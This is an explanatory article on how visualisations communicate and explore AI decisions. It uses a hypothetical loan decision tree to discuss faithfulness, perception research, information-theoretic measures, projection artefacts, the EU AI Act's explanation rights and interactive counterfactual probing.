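# Visualisation as a way to communicate and explore how AI systems reach decisions

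## What does it mean to show how an AI system reached a decision?

A visual explanation is a picture or interactive display meant to show why an AI system gave a particular output or how it generally behaves. Making such displays is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to let people examine how AI systems work. The display methods come largely from information visualisation, the study of how to draw abstract data so that people can reason with it. The audience includes the engineers who build a system, auditors, regulators, and the people whose loan or diagnosis depends on it.

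### Models, outputs and explanations

A model is a procedure that turns an input into an output. Developers of most current AI systems adjust this procedure automatically until it fits past examples, rather than writing it by hand, so even they may not know how it arrives at a given result. The output can be a score, a label, a passage of text or an act. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, counts both outcomes and actions as outputs. For a loan application the output is approval or denial, and for automated driving it could be the navigation itself. The report also defines an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or to the process behind it. Under that definition an explanation can be wrong or unintelligible and still be an explanation, because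 correctness and intelligibility are separate requirements.

A local explanation covers a model's decision on a single input, such as why a lender turned down a particular applicant. Researchers use the term global explanation for one that covers the model's behaviour across many inputs, such as how debt affects approval. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist, 2024) makes a related distinction between explainability, which concerns specific decisions, and transparency, which means disclosing the system itself, including its architecture, training data and development process. A lender could disclose all of this without helping an applicant understand why they were refused.

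The sequence of steps by which a system gets from an input to a decision is its decision flow. What counts as a step depends on the kind of system:

- In a decision tree, a model built as a branching series of questions about the input, the flow is the path from the top of the tree to one of its ends.
- In a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections, the flow is the activity of those units.
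- Many language models, which are neural networks that produce text, write a reasoning trace before they answer, and a reader can follow the flow in that text.
- An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Its flow is a series of actions, and the record of its messages, tool calls and results is the execution trace.

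Decision tree paths, network activity, reasoning traces and execution traces are not equally good evidence of how a system reached a decision. The path through a tree is the calculation itself. Network activity is also the calculation, but it consists of too many numbers for anyone to read without some translation. A reasoning trace is part of the network's output, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the output. An execution trace shows what an agent did but may not show why.

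### A loan refusal

A hypothetical lender uses a decision tree with two splits, the first on debt and the second on income. The splits sort applicants into four groups of equal size, each with a score. The average score is 60, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50.

| Debt | Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 15 | Refuse |
| High | High | 45 | Refuse |
| Low | Low | 85 | Approve |
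| Low | High | 95 | Approve |

Suppose an applicant has high debt and high income. The path starts at the split on debt and takes the high-debt branch, where the only possible scores are 15 and 45. At the split on income, it takes the high-income branch and ends at 45. The lender refuses the application because this score is five points below its threshold.

The path explains this one decision, while the table also shows that in general the model decides who gets a loan by debt alone. Both high-debt groups score below 50 and both low-debt groups clear it. Income changes the score by 30 points for people with high debt and by 10 for people with low debt, but it never changes the decision. The refused applicant would have scored 95 with low debt. Researchers call this kind of statement a counterfactual. Working out how many points debt and income each contributed to the gap between 60 and 45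 requires another method, called attribution.

### Telling and looking

People use pictures of a model to explain its decisions to others or to explore the model themselves. The lender may want to tell the applicant why the application failed, while an analyst at the lender may want to look through the model for anything odd, without knowing in advance what that would be. Visualisation research has long made this distinction. Van Wijk, in *Views on Visualization* (2006), separates presentation, where someone has a result to pass on, from exploration, where users do not know what is in the data. Brehmer and Munzner, in *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks* (2013), make a similar division between "present" and "discover". They also separate searches for a known target, such as California on an election map, from searches for an unknown one, such as whatever is unusual on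 the map.

The case for pictures is usually thought to be strongest for exploration. Fekete, van Wijk and colleagues (2008), in *The Value of Information Visualization*, give the example of a spreadsheet listing income and college degrees for each US state. A reader can find the richest state in a few seconds by running down a column. It is hard to see from the columns whether income rises with education and which states break the pattern, but plotting the states as dots shows a clear trend, with Nevada and Utah as exceptions. Fekete and colleagues conclude that visualisation helps most when people do not yet know what to ask, and that a database query is often better for a precise question. The applicant's question is precise, and for a tree this small, "your debt is too high" answers it about as well as any drawing.

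A picture that suits one of these uses can fail at the other. Suppose the lender sends the applicant a drawing of the tree that shows only the path to 45. The applicant can quickly read it and see the point, but an analyst could not learn from it that income never changes a decision, because the other three groups are missing. Now suppose the analyst has a screen with a dot for every past applicant and sliders for the cut-offs. The analyst can use it to discover that income makes no difference, along with much else, but an applicant given the same screen would first have to work out what to do with it. According to Van Wijk, each exploratory step takes the viewer's time, which is justified only if the knowledge gained is valuable enough, whereas a presentation has to work for people who know little about the topic and will give it little effort.

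People also differ in how much control they have over the picture. *What is Visualization Really for?* (2013) distinguishes the analyst, who both makes and reads pictures, from the presenter, who only makes them, and the viewer, who only reads them. An analyst who distrusts a display can redraw it, but the applicant has to accept the lender's choice of what to leave out. Most people are in the applicant's position. *Presentation-Oriented Visualization Techniques* (Kosara, 2016) points out that far more people read charts than make them, although research has concentrated on analysis and presenters mostly borrow analysts' chart types. Explainable AI has a similar history. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), many of its methods were developed with more emphasis on technical accuracy than on whether people could interpret the result.

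Users who are free to redraw a display can keep adjusting it until the pattern they hope for appears, which is a danger. The drawing method can also produce patterns of its own. Van Wijk once smoothed a simulation of the waves behind a ship and proudly showed the researcher a second set of waves at right angles to the first. The researcher replied that such waves were physically impossible, and they turned out to be a by-product of the smoothing. Van Wijk advises using visualisation to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means. The same advice applies to an analyst who thinks they have spotted a flaw in a model.

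The same picture can serve both presentation and exploration. Goodman, Borkin and Robitaille (2018), in *New Thinking on, and with, Data Visualization*, argue that it is easy to move between the two, and that scientists do better with tools that support both discovery and communication. The full loan tree has only four ends, so it would suit both the applicant and the analyst. The two purposes conflict more as models get larger, and the models that most need explaining are large.

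### Three tests of a visual explanation

Whether a visual explanation is any good depends on what one asks of it, and three demands are easy to confuse.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the lender's picture showed low income as the reason for the refusal, many applicants would believe it, since lenders do turn people down for that, but it would not match how the tree reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at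 it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

An explanation has to be checked against the model itself. One way is to change the applicant's debt and see whether the decision changes. Another is to scramble the model's learned numbers and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods that gave the same output after such scrambling and so explained nothing about the model. For large models, no single check is decisive. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

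A viewer understands a system to the extent that they come away with correct beliefs about it. One could test this by asking the refused applicant whether an even higher income would have helped. The right answer is no, because the model has only two income groups and the applicant is already in the upper one. A faithful drawing might not make that clear, since income is the last split on the path and a reader could easily mistake the last check for the decisive one. A correct answer is stronger evidence of understanding than a feeling of having understood, though studies often measure only the feeling. Faithfulness and understanding can also conflict. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but hard for its audience to follow, while a brief one may be clear but leave out much of what the system does.

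Appropriate reliance, on the common definition given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), means agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. A person may also get good results by accepting everything a highly accurate system recommends, without ever telling a good recommendation from a bad one. Suppose the applicant paid off the debt last month and the lender's file is out of date. The loan officer ought to override the refusal, but even a faithful, perfectly clear picture of the path to 45 will help only if it prompts the officer to check the debt figure.

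An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why reliance needs careful measurement. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but this gives no reason to think that people became better at spotting errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. Nor did explanations measurably differ in how they affected people's willingness to follow correct and incorrect advice.

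An explanation can help people judge when to rely on a system without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours words in a text, as if to show which ones mattered to its output, in a display called a heatmap. The system colours random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject outputs whose heatmaps highlight punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the colours have nothing to do with how the system produces its output.

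### From drawn trees to language models

Decision trees were easy to visualise because the structure of the model is already a diagram. By the late 1990s commercial data-mining software could draw them, and according to *Visualizing Data Mining Models*, seeing the tree could significantly change how people used such software. The same article described neural networks as harder to visualise. In *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1992) had already explained that a network stores what it has learned in many numerical parameters that individually mean little to a reader.

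Attempts to draw those numbers began in the 1980s with Hinton diagrams, which display the strengths of a network's connections. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), objected that these diagrams might reflect the network's layout only indirectly. Their "bond diagram" drew each unit as a circle and each connection as a triangle or line pointing to the next unit. The length of the triangle or line showed the connection's strength. They watched small networks learn simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether more than half of the inputs were on. The display revealed unexpected behaviour and errors in their code. On their ordinary workstation, it ran in real time only for networks of up to about 30 connections.

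Larger models needed computation to select and summarise what was shown on screen. In the mid-2000s this combination of computation and visualisation became known as visual analytics, which van Wijk's article, quoting the field's research agenda, defines as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". TensorBoard, a tool for inspecting models during training, followed in 2015. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) catalogues 542 papers with visualisation techniques meant to increase trust in AI. The intended users included practitioners or domain experts in 424 of these papers and beginners in 104. In 196 of the papers, the technique was not evaluated.

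Work on language models has also moved from parts to wholes. According to *DECODE* (2026), early displays showed single components, such as the attention patterns that govern how a model draws on different words of a text. Later ones traced information across the layers of the network. Recent tools display features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. *ConceptViz* (2025) lets a user start from a concept, find features that seem to match it and test whether they do. *DECODE* describes such tools as effective for targeted searches but unsuited to finding failures that nobody has suspected. Neuronpedia, a platform with a dashboard for each feature, has far broader coverage but gives users little help choosing which of thousands of features to open.

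## How does a picture carry an explanation from a model to the people who need it?

An explanation passes from a model to a person in several steps. An explanation method extracts information from the model, such as a path through a tree or a set of scores. A designer represents that information with positions, lengths, colours and other marks, a step that visualisation researchers call visual encoding. A viewer then reads the marks, forms a belief about the system and may act on it. Any of these steps can lose information or add something that is not in the model.

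### From the model to the viewer's decision

A European flight-scheduling project had trouble at nearly every step in explaining its model to the intended users. *The Flow of Trust* (van den Elzen, Andrienko and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers trained a neural network to revise each day's flight plans, mostly by delaying flights, so that no sector of airspace would exceed the number of flights it can safely handle in an hour. The developers replaced the flight paths in the original data with numerical features that suited the training method but that the users later found hard to understand. The developers also treated each flight as an agent that decides how long to wait, which did not match how the users reasoned about traffic, so any explanation of the model had to start from unfamiliar terms.

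The network was too complex to read directly, so the developers built a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. It combined decision trees up to 35 levels deep. A surrogate's outputs may differ from the network's on some inputs. Even where they match, the surrogate may have computed them differently, so its rules can describe steps that the network never took.

The visualisation developers condensed the trees for display, but this still did not make the model's behaviour clear. Another display showed the overloaded sectors clearing step by step as delays grew. Users who saw it accepted that the delays were broadly justified, but they could not check whether the delays were longer than necessary. They also wanted to know why the model delayed one flight and not another, which the surrogate's rules did not explain. They declined to adopt the system. A better drawing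 of the same rules would probably not have changed their minds, because the rules did not contain that answer.

Even for the small loan tree, the choice of explanation method matters. Suppose a method explains why the applicant scored 45, 15 points below the average of 60, by adding one fact at a time. If it adds the high debt first, debt lowers the score by 30 points and income raises it by 15. If it adds the high income first, income raises the score by 10 points and debt lowers it by 25. Both correctly add up to the 15-point difference, and a bar chart of either would look equally authoritative.

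Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, identify three causes of viewers' own errors: people misread the marks, the chart does not suit the question, or the conclusion is too vague to test. In one example, a scatterplot shows each patient's blood pressure and how far it pushed a model's prediction of diabetes progression up or down. A viewer judges by eye that blood pressure raises the prediction for most patients. A beeswarm plot, which spreads overlapping dots sideways so that crowded regions bulge, shows from the same data that this is wrong.

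Nuthalapati and colleagues built a tool that turns a viewer's written conclusion into a testable statement and adds a chart chosen to test it. In an online study of 25 people, 84% called the additional charts very helpful. When participants had missed an error with the original chart, they found it 56% of the time with the new ones. Because the study compares the same people before and after, some of the gain may come from looking again.

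Even when a picture gives people a correct belief about a model, what they do with that belief depends on many other things. Van den Elzen and colleagues point out that users may receive a perfect explanation and still distrust a model because its decisions are wrong. Others may see its flaws and trust it anyway because they trust the organisation behind it.

In the loan example, the links could go wrong in the following ways:

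| Link | What it can lose | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A debt repaid last month but still in the file | A pattern in past loans that no longer holds |
| Explanation method | The other three groups, if it reports only one path | A division of points that depends on the order of the sums |
| Visual encoding | The distance from 45 to 50, if colour shows only pass or fail | An apparent ranking, if one factor sits above another |
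| Viewer's reading | Differences too small to see | The belief that the last check was the decisive one |
| Belief and action | Doubts about whether the file is correct | Confidence in the lender's other decisions |

### How accurately people read marks

A designer can show the same number as a position on a scale, the length of a bar, the angle of a slice or the depth of a colour. People read some of these more accurately than others. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed an order, from most to least accurate:

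1. position along a common scale
2. position along separate, unaligned scales
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

Cleveland and McGill tested part of this order in two experiments, each with usable answers from 51 people. In both, participants judged what percentage a smaller quantity was of a larger one. The first experiment compared two kinds of bars. Some stood on a common baseline, so viewers could compare the positions of their tops. Others were segments of stacked bars that started at different heights, so viewers had to judge length. Average errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times those for position. The second experiment compared pie charts with bar charts of the same numbers. Errors were 1.96 times as large for the pie charts, where people mainly judge angle, and participants were more accurate with the pie chart for only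 3 of the 40 ratios. Cleveland and McGill found no difference in accuracy between people with technical jobs and people without technical experience.

Neither experiment tested colour. Cleveland and McGill hypothesised that it belonged at the bottom of their ranking, drawing on earlier psychophysics and their own experience with graphs.

These differences arise partly because perceived size is not always proportional to actual size. Psychophysicists describe the relation with a power law, *p = k·aᵅ*, where *a* is the actual magnitude and *p* the perceived one. For length, the exponent α is close to 1, so a bar twice as long looks about twice as long. The exponent is smaller for area and smaller still for volume, so people underestimate large differences in both.

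According to Weber's law, another regularity, the smallest difference people can detect is roughly proportional to the size of the thing they are judging. Two bars of 90 and 93 units are hard to tell apart because they differ by only about 3%. If each bar sits in a frame 100 units tall, the empty parts measure 10 and 7 units, and that difference is easy to see. A frame or a marked threshold can therefore make a small difference visible without changing the data.

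Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) included colour in their tests for *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*. They showed 105 people single marks without axes or gridlines and asked for each mark's value as a share of its full range. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, typical errors were about 9 percentage points for position measured from a fixed end, 11 for length, 15 for colour saturation, 19 for area and 21 for lightness. People judged tilt as accurately as position, which suggests that they misread pie charts because the area and arc of each slice compete with its angle, not because they are bad at judging angles. Each person gave only two answers per type of mark, and the researchers could not control the participants' screens, which matters most for the colour results.

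The order also changed with the task. When people saw a display for a tenth of a second and had to say whether it contained an odd one out, area worked best and length only moderately well, though the area stimuli may have offered additional cues. People who judged tilt accurately did little better than chance once the marks also varied in area. A diagram that uses the slope of a line for one quantity and the size of a symbol for another could have the same problem.

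Davis, Pu and colleagues, who repeated and extended the 1984 experiment, point out that the standard rankings describe an average observer and that individuals may rank the encodings differently.

Cleveland and McGill did not think the main purpose of a graph was to convey exact numbers, which a table does better. They assumed that more accurate judgements also make it easier to see patterns correctly.

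### Compression, distortion and cost

Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, argue that a picture is often meant to lose information, even though keeping more of the data would allow more accurate reading. They measure information by entropy, *H = −Σ p log₂ p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible value. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Identifying one of two equally likely values takes one bit, and identifying one of four takes two.

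The main example follows the price of a share over an hour. A reading every five seconds, stored as a 32-bit number, gives up to 23,040 bits. Averaging by the minute reduces this to 1,920 bits. Plotting the averages on a line chart where the eye can tell 128 heights apart leaves 420. An analyst who notes ten features of the line, such as how fast it rises, with eight possible values each, keeps 30 bits. The decision to buy, sell or hold takes fewer than two bits, so reaching it requires discarding nearly all the original information.

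Discarding can also mislead, so Chen and Golan weigh the gain against the harm and the effort:

*benefit / cost = (alphabet compression − potential distortion) / cost*

Alphabet compression is the entropy of the input minus the entropy of the output, where an alphabet is the set of all values that could occur. Potential distortion compares the actual distribution of input values with the one a viewer would reconstruct from the picture. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *Σ p log₂(p/q)*, where *p* is the probability the viewer assigns to a value and *q* is its actual probability. Cost is the energy needed to make and interpret the picture, though time or money can be used instead.

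In the loan model, for example, the four scores are equally common, so they carry two bits. Colouring scores below 50 red and the rest green leaves one bit, so the compression is also one bit. The distortion depends on what the viewer imagines each colour represents.

| What the viewer assumes | Compression | Distortion | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is 15 or 45, green is 85 or 95, all equally often | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
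| Red is always 15, green is 85 or 95 equally often | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Red is always 15, green is always 95 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The same picture is thus more useful to someone who already knows how the scores are spread. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2020) postulates more generally that viewers who know more about the data or the type of chart usually suffer less distortion. The standard example is the London Underground map, which straightens lines and evens out distances, discarding geography that passengers rarely need for counting stops or changing trains. Chen (2021), in *A Short Introduction to Information-Theoretic Cost-Benefit Analysis*, notes that a newcomer may assume that a line drawn straight is straight on the ground, while someone who lives nearby can fill in its true shape.

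The account is helpful for thinking about explanations because it directs attention to what a particular viewer will wrongly fill in, but it has serious gaps as a measuring tool. Someone has to question viewers to find out what they believe, and cost is even harder to determine. Chen and Golan concede that measuring the energy of human thought may not be feasible in most situations. A later paper, *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization: Case Studies and Empirical Evaluation* (2021), adds the consequences of errors to the cost, alongside computation and mental effort, but the three have no common unit.

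The distortion term can also grow without limit. Suppose one applicant in a million scores 30, and a viewer assumes that every red mark means 30. The distortion is then about 9.5 bits, although the data contain only about two. Chen acknowledges that the term can easily grow towards infinity, and he and other researchers have proposed bounded replacements.

The formula also doesn't distinguish mistakes that matter from those that don't. Misreading every 45 as 15 adds half a bit of distortion, and so does misreading every 85 as 95, but only the first would hide a near miss from a refused applicant. Because the formula compares whole distributions, a viewer who swapped 15 and 45 throughout would add no distortion. Applied to a single step, the formula would even rate a blank page highest if the viewer already knew how the scores were distributed. The picture's purpose has to be defined outside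 the formula, and Chen and Golan do let the final decision define the task.

Reviewers of the original paper asked for an experiment to show that the ratio was correct, but the journal eventually accepted the paper without one. Chen thinks the ratio explains fairly well why existing designs work, but reports only limited progress in using it to predict which designs will work.

### Algebraic tests of a drawing

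Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, propose tests that need no probabilities. They ask what happens to the picture when the data change. In their notation, α is a change in the data, ω is a change in the picture, *r₁* and *r₂* are ways of storing the data in a computer, and *v* is the drawing method. They connect these in one equation:

*v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁*

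The left side, read from right to left, means changing the data, storing them and drawing the result. The right side means storing and drawing the original data and then changing the picture. For a good design, each change in the data matches a change in the picture that viewers would naturally read in the same way. Three principles follow:

- Representation invariance: the same data should always give the same picture. Kindlmann and Scheidegger call a failure a hallucinator. In their example, a chart of men and women in senior management gives a different impression when someone lists the countries in another order, whereas a scatterplot does not.
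- Unambiguous depiction: different data should give different pictures. A failure is a confuser, a change in the data that viewers cannot see.
- Correspondence: important changes in the data should look important, and obvious changes in the picture should reflect important changes in the data. If an important change does not show clearly, the picture is a jumbler. If a striking change in the picture reflects nothing important, it is a misleader.

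The red and green loan chart has an obvious confuser. It would look exactly the same if the applicant's score were 15 instead of 45, so it doesn't show that the applicant missed approval by five points. A rise from 45 to 50 would turn the mark green, although it is only a sixth of the difference between 15 and 45.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the chart is for. The colours are right for someone counting refusals, to whom 15 and 45 are the same result, but not for an applicant deciding whether to apply again, to whom they are very different. *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021) states that, in general, every visualisation has hallucinators and confusers, so designers should choose confusers that suit the task and keep hallucinators to a minimum. Some confusers are deliberate. A lender might use two colours because it does not want to publish its scores. *Designing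 for Disclosure in Data Visualizations* (2025) separates confusers that result from a designer's decisions about what to disclose from those that result from the limits of perception.

Replacing the two colours with a gradual scale from red to green would remove the sharp step at 50. *Teru Teru Bōzu* (2023), a study of charts that show how data are distributed, warns that such steps can make continuous data look as if they fall into separate groups. But viewers would still have to tell 45 from 50 by colour, which people do poorly. A dot on a line from 0 to 100, with a mark at 50, solves both problems by placing 45 just short of the mark and 15 far from it.

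A drawing of the loan tree can fail the invariance test. A tree with the income question above the debt question could produce the same four scores. Viewers who take the top question to be the most important would conclude from one drawing that debt matters most and from the other that income does. The drawings should differ for someone who wants to follow the calculation, because the steps differ, but that difference misleads someone who wants to know how the score depends on the applicant.

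These tests cover only the drawing, not the faithfulness of the explanation behind it.

### When a projection creates the pattern

Pictures of neural networks are especially likely to show patterns created by the drawing itself. A network may represent each input as hundreds of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To show many such points on a page, analysts use a projection, which assigns each point a position in two dimensions.

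Some distortion is unavoidable. Four applicants can all differ from one another by the same amount, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but no four points on a flat page are all the same distance apart. Any flat drawing has to put some applicants closer together than others, which suggests groups that are not in the data.

A popular projection method called t-SNE tries to keep neighbours together and lets the rest go. It works in four steps:

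1. For each point, it gives every other point a probability that falls off quickly with distance, following a bell curve. It widens or narrows the curve so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The analyst sets this number, called the perplexity.
2. It places all the points on the page, often at random.
3. It computes a similar set of probabilities from the distances on the page, using a curve with a longer tail.
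4. It moves the points around to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The divergence, which Chen and Golan also use to measure distortion, increases much more when two true neighbours are separated than when two unrelated points are placed side by side. A tight group on the page is therefore some evidence of similarity, but other features are much less reliable. The method adjusts its curve to local crowding, so a dense group and a sparse one can come out the same size, which makes density a confuser. The gaps between groups mean little, since the probabilities for distant points are all close to zero. A low perplexity can break a single even cloud into clumps. If the starting positions are random, two runs on the same data can give different layouts, which is a hallucinator.

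Suppose an analyst at the lender projects a network's internal activity for thousands of applicants and sees a separate island of refusals. The island may be a group that the network treats differently, or an artefact of the projection. The analyst can repeat the projection with other starting positions and perplexities, then check in the original numbers whether the applicants on the island are closer to one another than to everyone else.

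Diagrams of nodes and links have similar problems. Kindlmann and Scheidegger give an example in which adding a few links rearranges the entire drawing, even though the order of the nodes hasn't changed, because the layout treats links as springs. A layout that uses height to show each node's rank stays as it was. *Does This Have a Particular Meaning?* (2024) presents Pattern Explainer, a tool that lists the patterns in the data that could have produced a shape the user selects in a network diagram. If it finds none, it warns that the shape is probably an artefact of the drawing. The same caution applies to the diagrams researchers now draw of language models' internal features.

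### Who needs the explanation

Even a drawing without such faults can explain something its viewer did not ask about. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists the kinds of question that earlier research distinguishes: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else. "How" questions call for a global explanation and "why" questions for a local one. "What if" and "how to" questions both call for counterfactuals, but "what if" starts from a given change and "how to" from a desired result.

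For the loan model, one could match people, questions and views as follows:

| Who asks | Question | A view that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How does the model use income, and does income ever change a decision? | The whole tree, with the score of every group |
| Credit specialist | Why does income matter more when debt is high? | A grid of scores by debt and income, next to repayment records |
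| Loan officer | What if the debt figure in this file is out of date? | The applicant's path, with inputs that the officer can change |
| Applicant | Why was I refused, and how could I be approved? | The score on a line with 50 marked, and a counterfactual in words |
| Auditor | How do refusals differ between groups of people, and on what data? | Outcomes side by side for each group, with a record of the data and model version |

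These people also trust a system for different reasons. According to van den Elzen and colleagues, an engineer trusts a model that trains smoothly and scores well in tests. Neither fact means much to end users, who trust outputs that fit what they already know. An evaluator, such as a certification body, wants to establish that the model is sound, well explained and suitable for its intended use. In a research project, the same person may hold all of these roles, and a display that satisfies its developers may serve nobody else.

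Job titles are only a rough guide to what someone can learn from a picture. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as reasoning about information from a model in light of the recipient's background knowledge and the context. By this definition, a decision tree with a few splits explains something to most people, but one with thousands may explain nothing to anyone, even though every step can be inspected.

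Sokol and Flach also adopt a distinction between functional understanding, which is enough to use something, and structural understanding of how and why it works. People can operate a light switch without knowing about circuits. The applicant needs a functional understanding of the loan model, which here means knowing that lower debt would lead to approval. The auditor needs a structural understanding, because a rule that works for one applicant may not hold for the next.

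Designers must also choose whether to show people only the machine's conclusion or the data behind it as well. Chen and Golan consider a one-way presentation suitable when the machine is always or almost always right. When it is not, they want people to see the input data alongside the result so that people can look for mistakes. The loan officer's case is of this second kind. A chart of the score and its reasons would not show that the debt had been repaid, but putting the debt figure and its date next to the path might prompt the officer to ask.

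### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, gives some of these people a legal right to information. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles relate to explanation.

Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide clear instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it.

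Article 86 is the one that would help the refused applicant. It lets a person ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. It applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is unclear from the article whether a five-point shortfall would count as a main element.

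None of the three articles requires a picture. Article 14 mentions interface tools and methods of interpretation, which may well be visual, but a lender could answer a request under Article 86 in a few sentences.

Under the Act as adopted, all three articles apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for these uses and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Those two articles may therefore take effect later than the original date. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends.

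## How does an interactive view let someone investigate a model?

An analyst who wants to know whether the loan model behaves sensibly has many questions, and most of them arise only during the work. An interactive view lets the analyst pursue them in a loop:

1. Notice a pattern. Many people with high incomes appear among the refusals.
2. Form a hypothesis. Perhaps the model refuses anyone with high debt, whatever they earn.
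3. Filter the display or change an input. The analyst hides everyone with low debt.
4. Compare the result with the hypothesis. Everyone still on the screen is a refusal, at both income levels.
5. Revise. The hypothesis survives, but the scores still vary with income, so the analyst next looks at what income does.

*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes software that supports this loop without programming. The software trains several models on a table of data, plots their errors and selects the model with the lowest error. The user clicks on a case to see which inputs influenced its prediction, looks at a ranking of the inputs across all cases, drops the weak ones and trains again.

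When two views of a model disagree, the user has found something to investigate. Schuler's demonstration uses a file of 891 passengers to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. In the local explanations for a 19-year-old man in third class and a 17-year-old woman in first class, class and sex ranked highest. In the global ranking, class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard ranked highest, and sex was near the bottom. Schuler dropped two other weak inputs and kept sex, but a user who saw only the global ranking might have removed it.

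### The basic operations

Ben Shneiderman's widely cited rule for designing interactive displays is "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". An analyst studying a model that scores applicants might start with everyone's scores, narrow the display to refusals within ten points of the threshold, and then open a single applicant's file.

Linked views show the same cases in several charts at once. When the analyst selects the near misses in a chart of scores, the charts of debt, income and age highlight the same people. Chatzimparmpas classified the interaction techniques in 525 of the catalogued papers on trust in AI. Users could connect related items in 395 of them and filter in 314. What-if questions were much rarer, appearing in 87 of the 542 papers in the full catalogue.

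Slicing means dividing the cases into groups and checking the model's performance in each. This can reveal poor performance in one group that the overall accuracy doesn't show. For example, a model that is right for 90% of all applicants could be right for only 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of them, if it is right for about 93% of the rest.

Comparing models can show whether a complicated one is worth having. Suppose a simpler loan model ignores income and gives everyone with high debt a score of 30 and everyone with low debt a score of 90. It would make exactly the same decisions as the lender's tree, so the difference between the two models would appear in a chart of scores but not in a chart of approvals.

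*Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reviews 143 papers and identifies six tasks that people perform on a model's data: present, explore, assess, compare, generate and improve. It notes that Shneiderman's operations were meant for exploring data and do not cover assessing or improving it. Someone investigating a model needs to do all three, and also to run the model on new inputs.

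*Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) describes Vizdom, a tool that lets a user spot a model's weakness in one view and test it in another. In one example, a model uses a car's fuel economy and horsepower to predict whether it comes from a particular country. A chart of horsepower, coloured by whether the model was right, shows that almost all the errors involve less powerful cars. In another panel, the user can enter values for an imaginary car, such as 15 miles per gallon and 160 horsepower, and see how the model classifies it.

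### Changing an input

Trying out an altered case is called counterfactual probing. The analyst can change the refused applicant's debt, income or both and run the model again:

| Debt | Income | Score | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 45 | none | Refuse |
| Low | High | 95 | +50 | Approve |
| High | Low | 15 | −30 | Refuse |
| Low | Low | 85 | +40 | Approve |

Lowering the debt reverses the decision, but lowering the income does not. The table also shows why changing one input at a time is not enough. The effects of the two separate changes add up to a gain of 20 points, but making both changes together gains 40, because income matters less when debt is low.

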